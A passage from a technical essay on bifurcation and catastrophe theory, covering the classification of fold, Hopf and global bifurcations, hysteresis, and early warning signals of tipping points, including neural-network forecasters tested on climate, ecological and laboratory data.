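A system may have a million state variables, but at most two of them appear in these formulas. The others contribute only plain quadratic terms. Michor (1985), in *Elementary Catastrophe Theory*, credits the proof to John Mather, Bernard Malgrange and others and gives the number of types for more parameters:

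| Parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Two state variables | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 14 | infinite |
| Three or more | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 | infinite | infinite |

Counting coefficients explains where the list ends. Two directions can be neutral at once only if the terms in x², xy and y² all vanish from V. That is three conditions, so the umbilics begin at three parameters. Three neutral directions require six terms to vanish, so they typically appear only with six parameters. V then begins with a cubic in three variables, which has ten coefficients. A linear change of coordinates in three variables has only nine numbers to choose, so at least one number remains that no change of coordinates can remove. Each of its infinitely many values gives a different type. In systems with two state variables, the same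 thing happens at seven parameters, where the three quadratic and four cubic terms can all vanish. This leaves a quartic with five coefficients, while a linear change of coordinates in two variables has only four numbers to choose.

Sources give different thresholds for when the number of transition types becomes infinite because they count different things. Sloane, in *Elementary catastrophes on n-dimensional manifold*, gives the sequence 1, 2, 5, 7, 11 for one to five parameters and notes that the next term is infinite, whereas *Catastrophe Theory for Γ-invariant Unfoldings with Applications to Quantum Many-body Theory* (2024) puts the change at codimension seven. Each cubic in the family has codimension seven, but only six conditions define the family as a whole, so a model with six parameters can encounter some member of it.

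Symmetry also changes the list of possible transitions. The example in the paper on quantum many-body theory has a symmetry that puts it outside Thom's classification, so it needs a separate one. According to *Classification of Singularities and Bifurcations of Critical Points of Even Functions*, increasing the number of parameters from four to five adds five new symmetric types for potentials with V(x) = V(−x). Without the symmetry, the same increase adds three. Both counts treat forms that differ only in sign as one.

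Thom's theorem cannot support the claim in *A Creepy World* that systems change regime in a "finite number of ways", because it gives no finite list for fourteen parameters and three or more state variables. The argument about paths gives a better reason. If a system with a potential drifts along a typical path, it meets only folds, whether it has one parameter or fourteen. The more complicated types occur at points, curves and surfaces in parameter space where folds come together, and the path misses them.

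Bifurcation points of higher codimension still matter because they determine how the folds around them are arranged. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) traces the dangerous boundaries in an ecosystem model back to a single point of codimension three. Someone who has found such a point knows which boundaries to look for nearby.

### Systems without a potential

Most models of economies have no potential, since they contain cycles or feedbacks that drive variables in a loop. For these systems the classification is shorter and incomplete. Kuznetsov finds the bifurcations of codimension two by following a fold or Hopf boundary and looking for points where a further degeneracy occurs. On a fold boundary, the coefficient of x² may vanish (cusp), a second real eigenvalue may reach zero (Bogdanov–Takens), or a complex pair may reach the imaginary axis (fold-Hopf). On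 a Hopf boundary, a second complex pair may reach the imaginary axis (Hopf-Hopf), or the coefficient of r³ may vanish (Bautin). These five are the only codimension-two bifurcations for equilibria of typical systems in continuous time.

Naming these bifurcations does not fully describe the behaviour near them. For the cusp, Bautin and Bogdanov–Takens bifurcations, higher-order terms do not change the qualitative local behaviour. For the other two they do, so the short equation is only a guide. In 1997, Kuznetsov considered the problem solved up to codimension three for equilibria in systems with two variables. For systems with more variables, he considered it solved only "in some sense" and up to codimension two, with results that are "necessarily incomplete".

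Other gaps have nothing to do with codimension. If the attractor is a cycle, its typical one-parameter bifurcations include period doubling, in which the system begins to need two rounds to return to its starting point. A cycle can also disappear by running into an unstable equilibrium, an event that is invisible in any small neighbourhood of that equilibrium. And after a fold, the system need not settle at another equilibrium. One of Kuznetsov's examples amounts to motion round a circle with

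dθ/dt = 1 + α + cos θ

For α slightly below 0, the system rests near θ = π. At α = 0 a fold removes the resting state, and for larger α the system keeps going round the whole circle. Kuznetsov adds that in systems with more than three variables, bifurcation values can fill parts of the parameter space too densely for anyone to chart them all.

For general systems, *Elementary catastrophes underlying bifurcations of vector fields and PDEs* proposes looking for points where a rule has a degenerate zero, as a potential would at one of Thom's catastrophes, and ignoring the direction in which the system moves around them. This gives a small set of solvable conditions, but they cover only a restricted class of bifurcations.

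### What a forecaster gains

Because there are only a few types of transition, a forecaster has only a few curves to fit. In the normal form of the fold, the eigenvalue of the stable equilibrium is −2√(−μ), so its square shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the bifurcation. In the normal form of the Hopf bifurcation, the real part of the eigenvalues is μ, so its magnitude shrinks in proportion to that distance.

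The difference is large enough to affect a forecast. In the equation of the first section, the eigenvalue of the lower attractor is −1.317 at a = 0.2 and −0.856 at a = 0.3, and the true threshold is a = 0.385. A forecaster who knows that a fold is coming draws a straight line through the squares of these eigenvalues, 1.735 and 0.732. It reaches zero at a = 0.373, which is 0.012 too low. One who assumes a Hopf bifurcation draws the line through the eigenvalues themselves. It reaches zero at a = 0.485, which is 0.100 too high, so the jump happens well before the forecaster expects it.

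*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* automates this kind of extrapolation. Its neural network takes records of the system's state and the bifurcation parameter, estimates how the recovery rate depends on the parameter, and predicts the parameter value at which the rate will reach zero. The training data come from simulations of fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations. Three types are few enough that many examples of each can be simulated. Predicting other types would require adding simulations of them to the training data.

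The method requires a record of the parameter, and in an economy it is unclear what the parameter is. The position along any path can serve as the one parameter, but the normal form's μ is some function of the real quantities, and the theorem shows only that such a function exists. One can calculate μ from the equations, as in the previous section, where it was m − n²/4, but if the equations are unknown, data may not help much. If debt, house prices and inequality have all risen together for ten years, any of the three will work as the parameter for as long as they keep doing so, and one cannot tell from the record which of them is moving the system towards the threshold.

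That becomes a problem as soon as somebody acts. In the cusp equation, x can represent the mood of a market that starts in its confident state, with b = 1 and a slowly falling. Without intervention, confidence collapses at a = −0.385. At a = −0.3 a regulator notices the danger and lowers b by weakening the self-reinforcement, for example by restricting loans for buying shares. But at a = −0.3 the confident state exists only while b is above 0.847, so a cut of about 15 per cent triggers the collapse that the regulator wanted to avoid, and mood drops from 0.53 to −1.06. If the regulator had lowered b below zero while a was still positive, the path would have gone round the point of the wedge and confidence would have declined gradually.

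The same measure thus prevents or causes the jump, depending on its timing. The regulator could not have predicted which from measurements up to a = −0.3, because b had not yet changed, and measurements along one path do not show the effect of leaving it. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* finds a similar difficulty in its ecosystem model, where the speed of change matters as well as the route. Reversing the trend comes too late to prevent tipping on some paths and itself causes tipping on others.

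## Which bifurcations make a system jump

When its parameters drift slowly, a system at rest typically reaches either a fold or a Hopf bifurcation. A fold removes the resting state, so the system has to move elsewhere. A Hopf bifurcation may only start a faint oscillation. In *Safe, explosive, and dangerous bifurcations in dissipative dynamical systems*, Thompson, Stewart and Ueda (1994) used this difference to classify bifurcations by whether the attractor changes continuously or discontinuously as a control parameter slowly passes its critical value. Dissipative systems lose energy and therefore settle down, as a pendulum with friction does.

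The list covers every type of bifurcation that a system typically undergoes when one parameter changes, including those that start from a cycle or from chaos. The version reproduced in Thompson and Sieber's *Predicting climate tipping points* (2010) has eighteen entries, of which four are safe, six explosive and eight dangerous.

### Safe, explosive and dangerous

At a *safe* bifurcation, a new attractor grows continuously out of the old one, and the system retraces its path if the parameter turns back. In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, for example, a cycle appears with radius zero, and the radius grows like √μ, where μ is the distance past the critical value. Thompson and Sieber mention the vibrations that start during machining and the flutter of aircraft fins as examples.

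They also warn that "safe" is a technical word. A straight column under a growing load begins to bend sideways at a critical load, and the bend grows continuously from zero. That meets the description of a safe bifurcation, and the column may still break. (The buckling of a perfectly straight column is a pitchfork, which needs exact symmetry, so it isn't among the eighteen.)

At an *explosive* bifurcation, the attractor suddenly becomes much larger, but the enlarged attractor still includes the neighbourhood of the old one. The motion round a circle from the previous section does this:

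dθ/dt = 1 + α + cos θ

The fold at α = 0 removes the resting state at θ = π, and the system begins to oscillate at full amplitude. At α = 0.01, one cycle takes about 44 units of time, and the system still spends 83 per cent of it within half a radian of π, a stretch that makes up only 16 per cent of the circle. If α falls below 0 again, the system immediately comes to rest in its old place.

At a *dangerous* bifurcation, the attractor disappears or loses its stability, and the system jumps to a remote attractor. The fold in dx/dt = a + x − x³ is the standard example. The table lists all eight types. Its last column, which describes how the basin of attraction shrinks beforehand, follows *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping* (Sieber and Thompson, 2011).

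| Dangerous bifurcation | What the system loses | How it happens | Basin beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static fold | An equilibrium | It meets an unstable equilibrium | Shrinks on one side |
| Cyclic fold | A cycle | It meets an unstable cycle | Shrinks on one side |
| Subcritical Hopf | An equilibrium | An unstable cycle closes in on it | Shrinks all round |
| Subcritical Neimark–Sacker | A cycle | An unstable motion with two independent rhythms closes in on it | Shrinks all round |
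| Subcritical flip | A cycle | An unstable cycle of twice the period closes in on it | Shrinks all round |
| Saddle connection | A cycle | It runs into an unstable equilibrium | Shrinks outside the cycle |
| Boundary crisis, regular saddle | A chaotic attractor | It hits an unstable cycle on the edge of its basin | Shrinks, with a fractal edge |
| Boundary crisis, chaotic saddle | A chaotic attractor | It hits an unstable chaotic set on the edge of its basin | Shrinks, with a fractal edge |

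The circle and the cubic equation both lose their resting state in a fold, and close to that state the two folds have the same normal form. The fold on the circle is explosive and the one in the cubic equation is dangerous because of what happens far from that state. On the circle, the path that leaves the old resting state leads back to it. Hobden and colleagues use a local definition, under which a bifurcation is dangerous if some neighbourhood of the old equilibrium contains no attractor for parameter values arbitrarily close to the critical one. By that definition every fold is dangerous, including the one on the circle. The definition is easier to check, but it does not distinguish a system that starts to oscillate through its old state from one that leaves it for good.

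### Two kinds of Hopf bifurcation

Whether a Hopf bifurcation is safe or dangerous depends on a single sign. In the supercritical case, the distance r from the equilibrium obeys

dr/dt = μr − r³

and in the subcritical case

dr/dt = μr + r³

while the phase advances steadily in both. For positive μ, the cubic term in the first equation stops the growth of the oscillation at r = √μ. In the second equation it speeds the growth up, and r goes to infinity. A real system has something further out that limits the oscillation. The simplest choice is a term in r⁵:

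dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵

The cycles of this equation satisfy r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ))/2. The plus sign gives a stable cycle, and the minus sign gives an unstable cycle that exists only for μ between −0.25 and 0.

| μ | Supercritical: stable state | Subcritical: stable states | Subcritical: radius of the unstable cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Rest | Rest | None |
| −0.2 | Rest | Rest, or a cycle of radius 0.85 | 0.53 |
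| −0.1 | Rest | Rest, or a cycle of radius 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.01 | Rest | Rest, or a cycle of radius 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | A cycle of radius 0.10 | A cycle of radius 1.00 | None |
| 0.1 | A cycle of radius 0.32 | A cycle of radius 1.04 | None |

Suppose a system is at rest while μ rises from −0.3. In the supercritical case, it oscillates with a radius of only 0.1 at μ = 0.01. In the subcritical case, it jumps from rest to an oscillation ten times as large. A disturbance can also cause this jump before the bifurcation, because the unstable cycle is the edge of the resting state's basin of attraction. At μ = −0.01, a push of 0.11 is enough to start the large oscillation, whereas in the supercritical case a push of any size dies out.

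If μ then falls, the large oscillation persists below μ = 0 until μ = −0.25, where the stable and unstable cycles meet at radius 0.71 and vanish in a cyclic fold.

In both cases, the eigenvalues at the resting state have real part μ, so small disturbances die out at the same rate before either bifurcation. Thompson and Sieber point out more generally that the recovery rate is a linear property, so the sign of the cubic term does not affect it. Finding that sign requires either the equations or disturbances large enough for the cubic term to matter.

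### Kuehn's definition of a critical transition

The classification describes what happens as a parameter passes its critical value. Kuehn builds the drift into the system itself, with fast variables x and slow variables y:

dx/dt = f(x, y)
dy/dt = εg(x, y)

Here ε is a small positive number, and y represents the control parameters. In the limit as ε goes to zero, the motion separates into slow motion, in which x sits at an equilibrium of the first equation while y drifts, and fast motion, in which x moves while y stays fixed. Kuehn calls a path made by joining slow and fast pieces end to end a *candidate*. A bifurcation point is a *critical transition* if some candidate reaches it by slow motion along a branch of stable equilibria and then leaves it by fast motion.

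A point can be ruled out quickly if the equilibrium is still stable with y fixed at its critical value. No fast path can then leave the equilibrium, so Kuehn concludes that there is no critical transition at that point.

| Bifurcation | Equation at the critical value | Critical transition? |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | dx/dt = x² | Yes |
| Supercritical Hopf | dr/dt = −r³ | No |
| Subcritical Hopf | dr/dt = r³ | Yes |
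| Supercritical pitchfork | dx/dt = −x³ | No |
| Subcritical pitchfork | dx/dt = x³ | Yes |
| Transcritical | dx/dt = −x² | Yes, for negative x |
| Cusp with −x³ | dx/dt = −x³ | No |
| Cusp with +x³ | dx/dt = x³ | For some directions of drift |

Among the remaining codimension-two points, the Bautin point makes a system jump only if its r⁵ term is positive. The Bogdanov–Takens and fold-Hopf points cause a jump when y drifts in suitable directions. Whether the Hopf-Hopf point does depends on the coefficients.

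At the critical value of a transcritical bifurcation, a system with x slightly below 0 runs away, while one with x slightly above 0 comes back and then follows the new equilibrium as it rises. Kuehn remarks that not every fast path escapes. In the epidemic model of the previous section, x is the number of infected people, which can't be negative, so only the gradual half of the bifurcation applies. An outbreak in that model therefore grows smoothly from zero, even though the transcritical normal form meets the definition.

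The definition assumes infinitely slow drift. If the parameter drifts at a finite speed ε, the system jumps only after the parameter has passed the bifurcation point. For a fold, Kuehn gives this overshoot as proportional to ε^(2/3), so drift eight times as fast carries the parameter four times as far past the fold before the system jumps. In the cubic equation, the overshoot is about 0.02 when the parameter a rises by 0.001 per unit of time.

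Hopf bifurcations can have a far longer delay. Suppose the real part of the eigenvalues is y, and y rises by 0.01 per unit of time. Between y = −0.5 and y = 0 a small disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 270,000. After the bifurcation it has to grow by the same factor to regain its original size, which it does only at y = 0.5. Until then the system appears to be at rest, even though its equilibrium is no longer stable. Random shocks would shorten the delay by keeping the disturbance from becoming so small.

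### Are changes of regime always abrupt?

Sornette and Cauwels wrote that changes of regime are abrupt and not progressive. The list of eighteen bifurcations gives this some support, since only one of the five that start from an equilibrium, the supercritical Hopf, is safe. The other four are the fold, the subcritical Hopf and two explosive types. But a count of types does not show how often each occurs. One safe type is enough to show that regime changes are not always abrupt, and the Hopf bifurcation is one of only two ways in which a stable equilibrium typically loses its stability.

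A system can also pass from one condition to a very different one without any bifurcation. The path around the tip of the cusp in the previous section is one example, and Sieber and Thompson describe a similar path that narrowly misses a fold in a climate system. The steady state shifts gradually, while recovery from disturbances slows and then speeds up again.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. According to *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, ecologists reserve the term "critical transition" for dangerous bifurcations and call the result of a safe or explosive one a regime shift. This usage makes abruptness part of the definition of a critical transition but not of a regime shift.

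Sornette and Cauwels's view has some merit, though, because a cycle whose radius is √μ grows very steeply at first. As μ rises from zero to any given value, the radius reaches a tenth of its final size in the first hundredth of that range and half in the first quarter. Someone with one observation a year could easily mistake this for a jump. Reversing μ would show the difference, because after a safe bifurcation the oscillation shrinks back along the same curve.

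### Hysteresis

After a dangerous bifurcation, reversing the parameter slightly does not return the system to its earlier state. An example is dx/dt = a + x − x³, where a rises slowly from −0.5 to 0.5 and then falls back at the same rate.

| a | x while a rises | x while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.191 | −1.191 |
| −0.4 | −1.160 | −1.160 |
| −0.3 | −1.125 | 0.786 |
| 0 | −1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | 1.125 |
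| 0.4 | 1.160 | 1.160 |
| 0.5 | 1.191 | 1.191 |

The system jumps up from −0.577 to 1.155 at a = 0.385, but it drops from 0.577 to −1.155 only at a = −0.385. To reverse a jump triggered by the last thousandth of the drift, a has to fall by 0.77. Returning a to 0, where the system had rested at −1, is not enough, because the system now rests at 1 there.

If a cannot go below −0.3, for physical or political reasons, the system cannot return this way. The alternative is to push x itself over the edge of the basin. This takes a push of just over 1 at a = 0 but only about 0.45 at a = −0.3, so lowering a makes the return easier even when it cannot cause the return on its own.

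Thompson and Sieber (2010) say in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* that dangerous bifurcations always produce hysteresis, so cutting carbon dioxide after a tipping point may not restore the earlier climate. Hobden and colleagues say only that they "usually" do, because avoiding hysteresis would require the new attractor to end at exactly the parameter value where the old one did, which would be an exceptional coincidence. The two values do coincide when the fold occurs on an invariant circle, because the fold that removes the equilibrium also creates the cycle.

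### Where the system lands

The normal form of the fold contains no second attractor. Kuehn measures the jump by the distance from the bifurcation point to the attractor that the fast path reaches. This distance is infinite in the normal forms of the fold, the subcritical Hopf and the subcritical pitchfork. For the transcritical bifurcation, it is zero or infinite, depending on the side.

An infinite distance here means that the equation lacks the information. A family of systems with the same fold makes this concrete:

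dx/dt = m + x² − cx³

For every positive c, a stable equilibrium vanishes at x = 0 when m rises to 0. The system then jumps to x = 1/c and returns only when m has fallen to −4/(27c²).

| c | Eigenvalue at m = −0.0001 | State after the jump | m at which it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.0218 | 0.1 | −0.0015 |
| 1 | −0.0202 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.0200 | 10 | −14.8 |

Shortly before the fold, the three systems rest at nearly the same x, and their eigenvalues differ by less than a tenth. Yet the last system jumps a hundred times as far as the first, and the parameter has to go back ten thousand times as far to reverse the jump. An analyst with excellent data from the years before a collapse could therefore get the threshold right and still not know whether the drop beyond it will be minor or ruinous. Data on earlier collapses of the same system, or a model that is accurate far from the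 threshold, might show which to expect. Even then, x measures only what the modeller chose to include, so an analyst who knows how far an index of confidence will fall would still not know how many people will lose their jobs.

If there are several remote attractors, it may be impossible in practice to predict which one the system will jump to. The old attractor can end on a fractal boundary between the basins of two others. Thompson and Sieber explain that arbitrarily small differences in how the system passes the bifurcation can then change where it ends up, and they regard this as common. A modeller would have to run the model many times from slightly different starting points to see the range of outcomes.

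### Bifurcations that no equilibrium reveals

Global bifurcations are out of reach of the local theory in another way, because it cannot say when they occur. Consider

dx/dt = y
dy/dt = μy + x − x² + xy

This system has an equilibrium at (1, 0), whose eigenvalues have real part (μ + 1)/2 near μ = −1, and another at (0, 0), which is always unstable. At μ = −1 the equilibrium at (1, 0) undergoes a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, which is a safe type, and a small stable cycle grows around it. The cycle widens as μ rises, until at about μ = −0.8645 it runs into the equilibrium at (0, 0) and is destroyed in a saddle connection, which is a dangerous type of bifurcation.

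Neither equilibrium changes stability when the cycle collides with (0, 0). The eigenvalues there are about 0.66 and −1.52, well away from zero, and the real parts of those at (1, 0) crossed zero earlier, at the Hopf bifurcation. The normal form of the Hopf bifurcation describes how the cycle begins but doesn't include the second equilibrium, so it can't be used to find the collision. That requires following trajectories all the way around, which usually means computing them. As the cycle nears the collision, it takes longer and longer to complete, because motion is slow near an unstable equilibrium.

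A boundary crisis occurs when a chaotic attractor, a bounded set of states through which a system wanders without ever repeating itself, collides with an unstable state on the edge of its basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, found one in a climate model with about 100,000 variables. The overturning circulation carries warm water north through the Atlantic. At a carbon dioxide concentration of 360 parts per million, the model has a strong circulation of about 16 million cubic metres per second and a much weaker one, with an unstable chaotic state on the boundary between their basins. The researchers located this state by edge tracking, which repeatedly narrows the gap between a starting state that recovers and one that collapses. At higher concentrations, the strong circulation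 collides with the unstable state and is no longer an attractor.

They also ran the model to the year 3000 under three emission scenarios, with ten simulations each. The strong circulation survived under low emissions. Under high emissions it collapsed in every run, within about a century of 2100. Under intermediate emissions it collapsed in some runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in their starting weather and ocean conditions. Global warming differed by up to 1 °C depending on whether the circulation collapsed.

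Börner and colleagues caution that the model is too simple for these results to serve as projections. The results are still a useful example of a global bifurcation, because the model has a range of conditions in which either outcome is possible rather than a sharp tipping point. Just past the crisis, the vanished attractor still holds the system for centuries or even millennia, while the circulation alternates between behaving like the old strong state and behaving like the unstable one.

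## Warning signs before each type of bifurcation

Near a bifurcation, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. They can disturb a system in a laboratory and time its recovery, but they can't do this with an ocean current or a national economy. Small shocks hit both all the time, however, and the effects accumulate more when recovery is slower. Slowing down should therefore appear in ordinary records as larger and longer-lasting fluctuations. Statistics that measure these changes are called *early warning signals*.

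### How slow recovery changes the fluctuations

Let y be the distance from the equilibrium, s the strength of the random shocks and r the recovery rate, which is the eigenvalue with its sign reversed. (In the previous section r was the radius of a cycle.) Near the equilibrium

dy = −ry dt + s dW

where dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier shocks. Over a short time dt, recovery multiplies y by 1 − r dt, which lowers its variance V by 2rV dt, while the shocks raise V by s² dt. The variance settles where the two balance:

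V = s²/(2r)

After an interval Δ, a deviation y has shrunk on average to ye^(−rΔ). The correlation between successive readings, or *lag-1 autocorrelation*, is therefore

e^(−rΔ)

As r falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the correlation approaches 1.

The type of bifurcation determines how fast this happens. In the fold dx/dt = m + x², the stable equilibrium is at −√(−m) and r = 2√(−m). In the transcritical and pitchfork normal forms, the equilibrium at 0 has r = −μ when μ is negative, so r is proportional to the distance from the bifurcation. The table uses readings one unit of time apart.

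| m or μ | Fold: r | Fold: variance | Fold: correlation | Transcritical or pitchfork: r | Variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.25 s² | 0.14 | 1 | 0.5 s² | 0.37 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 s² | 0.37 | 0.25 | 2 s² | 0.78 |
| −0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 s² | 0.67 | 0.04 | 12.5 s² | 0.96 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5 s² | 0.82 | 0.01 | 50 s² | 0.99 |

From the first row to the last, the variance rises tenfold before a fold and a hundredfold before the other two bifurcations. The fold therefore gives a weaker signal than the other two, although it is the standard dangerous bifurcation. Three quarters of the way to the threshold, the variance before a fold has only doubled.

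The variance depends on the shock strength s, but the correlation does not. If the shocks double in strength, the variance quadruples even though the system is as stable as before. Conversely, Kuehn shows that if the shocks weaken as a Hopf bifurcation approaches, with s² proportional to the remaining distance, the variance levels off and gives no warning. Computing both statistics is therefore worthwhile.

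Both formulas assume small shocks. At m = −0.01, the edge of the fold's basin is 0.2 away from the equilibrium. With s = 0.01, the typical fluctuation is 0.016, which is safe. With s = 0.1, it would be 0.16, and a run of shocks towards the edge would probably have carried the system over it long before then, without any bifurcation.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes another sign, lopsided fluctuations, which come from the approaching edge and not from slow recovery. At m = −0.01, a system displaced by 0.05 towards the edge returns at a speed of 0.0075, and one displaced by 0.05 the other way returns at 0.0125. The system therefore spends more time on the side nearer the edge.

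Before a Hopf bifurcation, the variance grows in inverse proportion to the distance, as in the right half of the table. The correlation is less dependable, because the system oscillates as it recovers. If the shocks are equally strong in both directions, the correlation is

e^(−rΔ) cos(ωΔ)

where ω is the angular frequency of the oscillation. With four readings per cycle, the cosine is zero, and the correlation stays at zero however close the bifurcation is.

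Some global bifurcations may show no slowing down in the usual sense. Before a cycle runs into an unstable equilibrium, the warning sign is a fall in the cycle's frequency, according to earlier work that Hobden and colleagues cite.

### Telling one type from another

The autocorrelation of a single series is one number, so it cannot show whether one real eigenvalue is approaching zero or a complex pair. *Vector autoregression* uses several series at once. It fits the equation

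yₙ₊₁ = Ayₙ + shocks

where yₙ is the list of deviations at reading n and A is a matrix. With only one series, A is the lag-1 autocorrelation. With several, each eigenvalue of A equals e^(λΔ) for some eigenvalue λ of the system, so the fit gives an estimate of all of them. A single real λ rising to zero indicates a fold, and a complex pair whose real part rises to zero indicates a Hopf bifurcation.

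Hobden and colleagues tested this on simulations of three systems, each with two variables, a slowly drifting parameter and weak noise. In the fold system, the estimated leading eigenvalue rose towards zero, as it should. The slow variable's autocorrelation also rose, though unevenly, while the fast variable's showed no useful trend. In the subcritical Hopf system, the method at first gave two separate real eigenvalues instead of a complex pair, but it detected the oscillation more reliably as the bifurcation approached.

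The third system is the most instructive:

0.01 dx/dt = y − x²(1 + x)
dy/dt = p − x

The parameter p starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.005 per unit of time. At p = 0 the system undergoes a *singular Hopf bifurcation*, in which a fast and a slow variable lose stability together. The system's eigenvalues can be calculated from its equations.

| Time | p | Real part of the leading eigenvalue | Real part of the other eigenvalue |
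|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.79 | −127 |
| 40 | 0.2 | −2.0 | −50 |
| 60 | 0.1 | −5.8 | −17 |
| 70 | 0.05 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the first 62 units of time, the slowest recovery becomes more than twelve times faster, so anyone watching only the leading eigenvalue would conclude that the system was becoming safer. The real parts then meet at −10, the eigenvalues become a complex pair, and the system loses all its stability in the last 18 units. In the simulation, the early warning came from the other eigenvalue, which rose throughout. Extending its rise in a straight line would probably predict the bifurcation too early, because the rise slows once the two eigenvalues have met.

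Getting this information requires a lot of data. Hobden and colleagues used windows of 250 to 1,250 readings and point out that estimating more numbers from the same record makes each estimate less certain. A quarterly economic series takes more than sixty years to produce 250 readings.

In Kuehn's predator-prey model, the type of bifurcation can be misread even with plenty of data. Two parameters drift towards a Bogdanov–Takens point, where a fold boundary touches a Hopf boundary. In the coordinates of the normal form, the variance of one variable grows like 1/d, where d is the distance to the point, and that of the other grows like 1/√d, as before a fold. But an ecologist counts prey and predators, and each count mixes the two variables. At d = 0.01 the first term is 100 and the second is 10, so the first dominates the variance of both counts. Averaged over 50 simulated runs, both variances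 grew like 1/d, and the curve expected for a fold did not fit. An ecologist could reasonably have predicted a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, which is safe, but the system actually jumps to a distant equilibrium where prey are many times more abundant.

Whether a warning sign appears can also depend on which variable is measured. In Kuehn's model of an epidemic on a social network, the number of infected people gave no useful warning of the outbreak, but the number of links between healthy people did.

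### Neural networks trained on normal forms

A neural network can learn the warning signs from simulated examples without anyone choosing a statistic in advance. Thomas Bury and colleagues published such a classifier in 2021. The network in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* estimates the critical parameter value. Its mean error was about 9 per cent on simulated ecological and climate models that were not in its training data.

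Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues compared these two networks with simpler statistics and with their own network, TipPFN, in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026). They trained TipPFN on about a million simulated tasks built from fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations. It estimates the remaining distance to the bifurcation and can use a few complete records of the same system as examples. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a series heading for a transition above one that is not, so guessing would score 0.5.

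| Test | Trend in variance | Bury's network | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Hopf | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Transcritical | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Atlantic circulation model, slow forcing | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Atlantic circulation model, fast forcing | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
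| Sound oscillations in a combustor | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Extinction of water fleas | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Without examples, TipPFN did little better than guessing in two of the three tests on real data. With two examples, it did well on seizures and water fleas. A patient's records may include earlier seizures to use as examples, but the same national economy has seldom had two comparable collapses. With fast forcing, the methods without examples did worse than guessing because they rated the safe runs as more dangerous.

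The network with the 9 per cent error averaged 0.44 here, although it also received the control parameter. The comparison puts the older networks at a disadvantage because they need at least 500 readings, and Sevinchan and colleagues had to stretch windows of at most 128 readings to that length. But most real records are short, which limits the usefulness of a method that fails on them.

### A laboratory collapse with a known threshold

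Scheffer and colleagues report that experiments with lasers and neurons have confirmed critical slowing down at bifurcations. An experiment with cyanobacteria more closely resembles the collapses that worry ecologists. These microbes need light, but too much of it inhibits their growth. Because a population must be dense to shade itself, there is a threshold under strong light at which it collapses through a fold bifurcation.

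Annelies Veraart and colleagues published the experiment in 2012 and concluded that recovery rates reflected the distance to the tipping point. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* uses their data as a test. The population collapsed at a light intensity of 1,091 micromoles of photons per square metre per second. The paper's network made seven predictions, each from a different stretch of the record. Three of those stretches ended at 879, about four fifths of the way to the threshold. The predictions had a mean error of 3.8 per cent, and a method based on lag-1 autocorrelation alone was less accurate in every case. TipPFN, without any examples, predicted the date of the collapse to within about a week.

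This is good evidence that the signs exist in a living system and precede the transition. But the conditions were favourable, because the experimenters controlled and recorded the light, so they knew the control parameter, and the population had a fold to approach. An economist first has to identify the control parameter and establish that the economy has a fold to approach.

### Windows, trends and noise with a memory

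Estimating a recovery rate r requires a record that covers many recoveries. The standard error of r is about √(2r/T), where T is the length of the record, so reducing the error to 20 per cent of r requires a record about fifty times as long as the recovery time 1/r. Taking readings more often hardly helps, because readings taken close together contain much the same information. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) gives the example of a person's balance. Corrections take about a third of a second, so half a minute contains about ninety of them. A few decades of data may not be enough for the deep ocean.

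Analysts usually compute the indicators in a sliding window along the record, and choose its length as a compromise between accuracy and resolution in time. For the fold in the first table, 20 per cent accuracy requires a window of 25 units of time at m = −1 and 250 units at m = −0.01. If m rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the 250-unit window ending at m = −0.01 starts at m = −0.26, so the estimate averages over most of the slowing down it is meant to detect.

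The equilibrium also moves within the window, from −0.51 to −0.10, which alone produces a variance of about 0.012. With s = 0.01, the fluctuations at the end of the window have a variance of 0.00025, nearly fifty times smaller, so an analyst has to remove the trend first. Subtracting the best straight line still leaves a variance of about 0.0003 from the movement, more than that of the fluctuations, because the equilibrium follows a curved path. A flexible curve can follow it more closely, but one that is too flexible also removes the slow fluctuations that provide the warning.

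Kuehn compared several procedures on a simple model of the Atlantic circulation whose fold is at a freshwater flux of 0.964 (in the model's units). All of them captured the rise in variance and estimated the threshold at between 0.92 and 0.95, slightly late because of the drift. The sliding window without detrending deviated most from the theory. These results are good, but the simulated records ran as far as 0.95, covering the entire approach. The sliding-window curves were also averages over 100 or 1,000 runs, whereas the real ocean provides only one.

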